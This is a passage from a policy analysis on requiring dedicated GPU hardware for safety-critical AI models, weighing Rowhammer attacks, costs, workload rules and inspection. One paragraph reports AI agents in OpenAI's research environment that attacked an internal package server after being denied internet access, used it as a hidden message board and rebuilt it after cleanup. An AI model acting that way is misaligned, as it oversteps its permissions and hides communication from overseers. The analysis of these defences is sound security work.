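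Policy institutes have focused on frontier models. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to protect strategic AI systems from "theft, malicious modification, and sabotage". The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* assesses how well existing standards suit data centres that train frontier models and have one owner and one tenant. Neither paper addresses cases such as a hospital renting part of a GPU. ANSSI's advice, which covers ordinary organisations, comes closest.

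### The case against

No criminal or state is known to have used GPU Rowhammer. Enoch Root (2026), writing for the security company Kaspersky, describes taking over a server through its GPU as a "complex, largely theoretical attack" and calls GPUThor only partially effective.

Supporters of a requirement can reply that nobody might notice a silent change to a weight, so it would go unreported. That is true, but it isn't evidence that such attacks have happened. The possibility justifies precautions where one wrong output could kill someone, but it is a weak reason to impose the same cost on every model with a safety function.

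The flaw is also known to affect only a few GPUs. Researchers have flipped bits on five workstation and desktop cards, but not on any card with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Lin and colleagues add that the A100 and later server GPUs can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that triggered it. This would make it harder for a neighbour to crash everything on the chip, but it does not stop silent errors.

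A regulator could ban sharing only on the five cards known to be vulnerable, but that list had one card in July 2025 and would need regular updates. A regulator could instead allow sharing only on GPUs that had passed independent tests. That would rule out sharing on most current products until someone paid for the tests.

A more serious objection to a rule about GPUs alone is that software flaws and wrong settings can expose data even when the GPU is dedicated. The SemiAnalysis audit and Wiz's research found routes to other customers' data that did not depend on GPU memory. An owner might spend the whole security budget on a dedicated GPU and leave the model's replies in a badly protected queue. A dedicated host would block some of these routes but would not protect the queue. This objection supports a broader duty to examine everything the model shares with other customers.

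Others object that dedicated hardware is wasteful. *Guardian* (Pavlidakis, Vasiliadis and colleagues, 2024) argues that sharing makes better use of money, energy and power. It aims to make sharing safe for tenants who don't trust each other, and a ban on sharing would prevent anyone from using such a solution.

The major cloud providers do not appear to have taken a public position on requiring dedicated hardware for some models, but they sell fractions of GPUs, and AWS recommends MIG for services with several tenants. NVIDIA takes a middle position. In its August notice, it tells customers to review how they share GPUs but does not tell them to stop.

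A ban could also outlast the problem that justified it. If NVIDIA released a GPU whose partitions each had encrypted memory with strong error correction, a rule against sharing a physical chip would still forbid two hospitals from sharing one, while allowing each to use an older card with weaker memory. Lawmakers could permit any arrangement that an independent laboratory found as safe as a dedicated chip, but that would require the difficult technical judgement that the simple rule was meant to avoid.

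### What if the tenant runs hostile code itself?

The main objection to dedicated hardware is that these attacks can work without a second user on the GPU. In GPUThor's takeovers with ECC on, the attacker was the only user. Gururaj Saileshwar, who worked on both GPUBreach and GPUThor, says GPUBreach "affects every GPU user", including a developer who runs untrusted software on a laptop (University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*). A dedicated GPU would not protect a hospital's model from a hostile software package that the hospital itself installed next to it.

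AI agents make this more likely, because they write and run code that nobody has read. Nanos and colleagues describe incidents in OpenAI's research environment that took place before its agents reached Hugging Face and did not require a second customer. In May 2026, an agent that could not get internet access for its task attacked an internal server that supplied software packages. Other agents then used the server to leave one another messages, and by late June a newer model had found a way to run code on it. OpenAI cleared the server on 4 July, but the agents had re-established their message board by 8 July.

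Dedicated hardware is not enough, as the objection shows, but it still makes an attack harder. On a shared GPU, an attacker needs only an account and a means of payment. On a dedicated GPU, the attacker must first get a program past the model's owner, who has some control over what runs there. The owner may also notice the program while it runs. With ECC on, GPUThor searched for usable errors for about four days, and an unfamiliar program running that long should stand out on a GPU that has only one job.

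### A rule on workloads

A hardware requirement would need to limit which code may run on the same machine as the model. Thiergart and colleagues propose enclaves in which accelerators would run only code that the laboratory had tested, authorised and cryptographically signed. AI models could still carry out research experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves.

A simpler version could work for a hospital or the owner of a filter:

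- Only programs on a short approved list may run on the GPU or its host.
- Experiments, customers' programs and code written by AI agents run on other machines.
- The owner accepts model files only in formats that cannot contain programs.

ANSSI recommends the last of these and says organisations should forbid unsafe formats such as pickle. It also recommends separate environments for training, deployment and production, each with its own accounts and passwords. An intruder who broke into the training system would then not automatically reach the model that patients depend on.

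A signature proves who approved a program, but not that the program is harmless. If a reviewer misses a hostile package, it gets a valid signature. An approved serving program can also contain a flaw that lets an attacker run other code. Thiergart and colleagues point out that an attacker might also combine several permitted operations to leak data, and that current accelerators cannot prevent this. One remedy they suggest is to allow only larger, pre-assembled GPU programs that someone has checked as a whole.

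The workload rule would be easiest for owners whose software rarely changes. A hospital might update its model a few times a year and could review each update. The rule would be harder for a frontier laboratory, where researchers may change their code many times a day. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that some of their requirements are "significant departures from current day standard practice". A dedicated hardware rule would instead be hardest for small operators, since the hardware is expensive for them but cheap for a laboratory.

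### What would dedicated hardware cost?

Suppose, for illustration, that a GPU rents for $3.50 an hour, a seventh of a GPU for $0.50, and a server with eight GPUs for $28.

| What the owner runs | Only the capacity it needs | Whole GPUs | Whole eight-GPU hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter that needs one-seventh of a GPU | $0.50 | $3.50 | $28 |
| Three such filters | $1.50 | $3.50 | $28 |
| A model that needs 76 GPUs | $266 | $266 | $280 |

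Running the single filter continuously for a year costs $4,380 on a shared GPU, $30,660 on its own GPU (seven times as much) and about $245,000 on its own host (56 times as much). The large model needs nine and a half servers, so its owner would pay for ten, which adds about 5% to the cost.

A sevenfold price increase is close to the upper limit for moving to a dedicated GPU. The increase would be smaller if providers charge more than a seventh of the full price for a seventh of a GPU, as they may. An owner with three filters can put them all on one dedicated GPU and pay a little over twice as much as before. An owner with one filter could rent a smaller card. If that card cost a quarter as much as the large one, the filter would cost $0.875 an hour, or 1.75 times the original price.

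In this example, a dedicated GPU costs the filter's owner an extra $26,280 a year. If an altered filter would cause $10 million of harm, a dedicated GPU is worth the extra money when it lowers the yearly chance of that harm by more than about one in 380. Nobody has published an estimate of this chance.

Instead of renting a dedicated GPU, the owner could run three copies of the filter on separate shared hosts for $1.50 an hour, less than half the price. If the copies voted on each message, a neighbour who altered one copy could not change the result. Voting would also catch some software attacks that a dedicated GPU would not stop. It would fail if someone altered the file from which all three copies are loaded, and running three copies would give an attacker three places from which to observe the filter. This may still be the better purchase for a filter that only answers "safe" or "unsafe",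 but a flat ban on sharing would rule it out.

### Whom would a rule burden?

The burden depends on how much the owner spends on everything else. At the same prices, moving the filter to a whole GPU would raise the total bill by about 6% for a company that pays $50 an hour for its main model. For a small company that pays $2 an hour, the bill would more than double, from $2.50 to $5.50 an hour. Small companies may also pay a higher rate, because short-term GPU capacity costs twice as much as long-term capacity, according to The Next Web.

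If no law requires the small company to have a filter, it might respond to the rule by removing the filter, which would make the service less safe. Several companies could avoid this by sharing a filter service whose operator controls all the code on the GPU. Seven companies, for example, could send their messages to the same card and split the cost, and none of them could hammer its memory. But an altered filter would then affect all seven.

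Academic computing could also suffer if the rule applied to machines instead of models. OSG coordinates a shared pool of research computers that has included A10 and RTX 2080 Ti GPUs. Both use GDDR6 memory, although nobody has shown either to be vulnerable. After NVIDIA's notice in August, OSG asked the operators to list their GPUs and check their protections. A general ban on sharing would affect all the pool's users, few of whom are likely to run safety-critical models.

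A rule that applied to the model would require the owner of a medical model to run it outside the shared pool, without changing the pool itself. The owner cannot judge a cloud service without knowing what hardware it shares between customers, so the provider would also have to tell customers whether the GPU, host and network are dedicated.

Requiring dedicated hardware would make little difference to the clusters that frontier laboratories rent for themselves. It might affect a smaller inference provider on a neocloud more. The provider's models may already fill whole servers, but if the rule required a dedicated cluster, the provider would also have to pay for a separate network.

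### How could anyone check?

A tenant can run some security checks from its own account. A free program from SemiAnalysis takes a few minutes to compare a machine's software with versions known to be unsafe. It can also test whether the 2025 flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit can still be exploited. But the program covers only what a customer can see, so Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis also interview providers and their customers about how the systems are built.

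No test run from inside a machine can prove that it has only one tenant. A tenant that sees no neighbours may be alone, or the provider may have hidden the others well. An inspector would need the provider's records of which customer used each GPU and host, and when. Those records should cover an extended period, because scheduling software can move a new program onto a machine minutes after an inspection.

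Records can also be wrong. Conference Intel's account of the Fly.io talk mentions NVLink cables that data-centre technicians had installed without authorisation. Such cables could connect GPUs that were meant to be separate, and an inspector who read only the configuration files might miss them. Someone would have to look inside at least a sample of the servers. Inspection is harder in the largest data centres, where NIST says scale and complexity pose "tremendous challenges for monitoring, logging, and real-time anomaly detection".

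Attestation could replace some of these visits. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) examines confidential computing as a basis for verifying AI work in data centres and for future minimum requirements. A GPU in NVIDIA's confidential mode is assigned to a single VM, so a valid attestation report would be good evidence that no other VM shares the chip. The report would not show who else uses the host or network, or which programs run inside the VM. Attestation is also weakest against a dishonest provider, who could forge the evidence with an attack like TEE.fail.

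An inspector could check the workload rule by comparing the approved list with the attested VM image and the logs of what ran afterwards. Memory-error records could also show signs of hammering. But Lin and colleagues warn that the GPU's count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand and then mostly stops rising. An inspector who saw only a yearly total could miss an attack, so the operator would have to record the count often.

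A duty to show adequate separation would be harder to check than a ban, because each owner would need expert evidence about the same few products. Independent laboratories could reduce this work by testing each combination of GPU and sharing method once and issuing a certificate that many owners could use. If researchers published a new attack, the laboratory would have to withdraw the certificate, and every owner who relied on it would need somewhere else to run their model.
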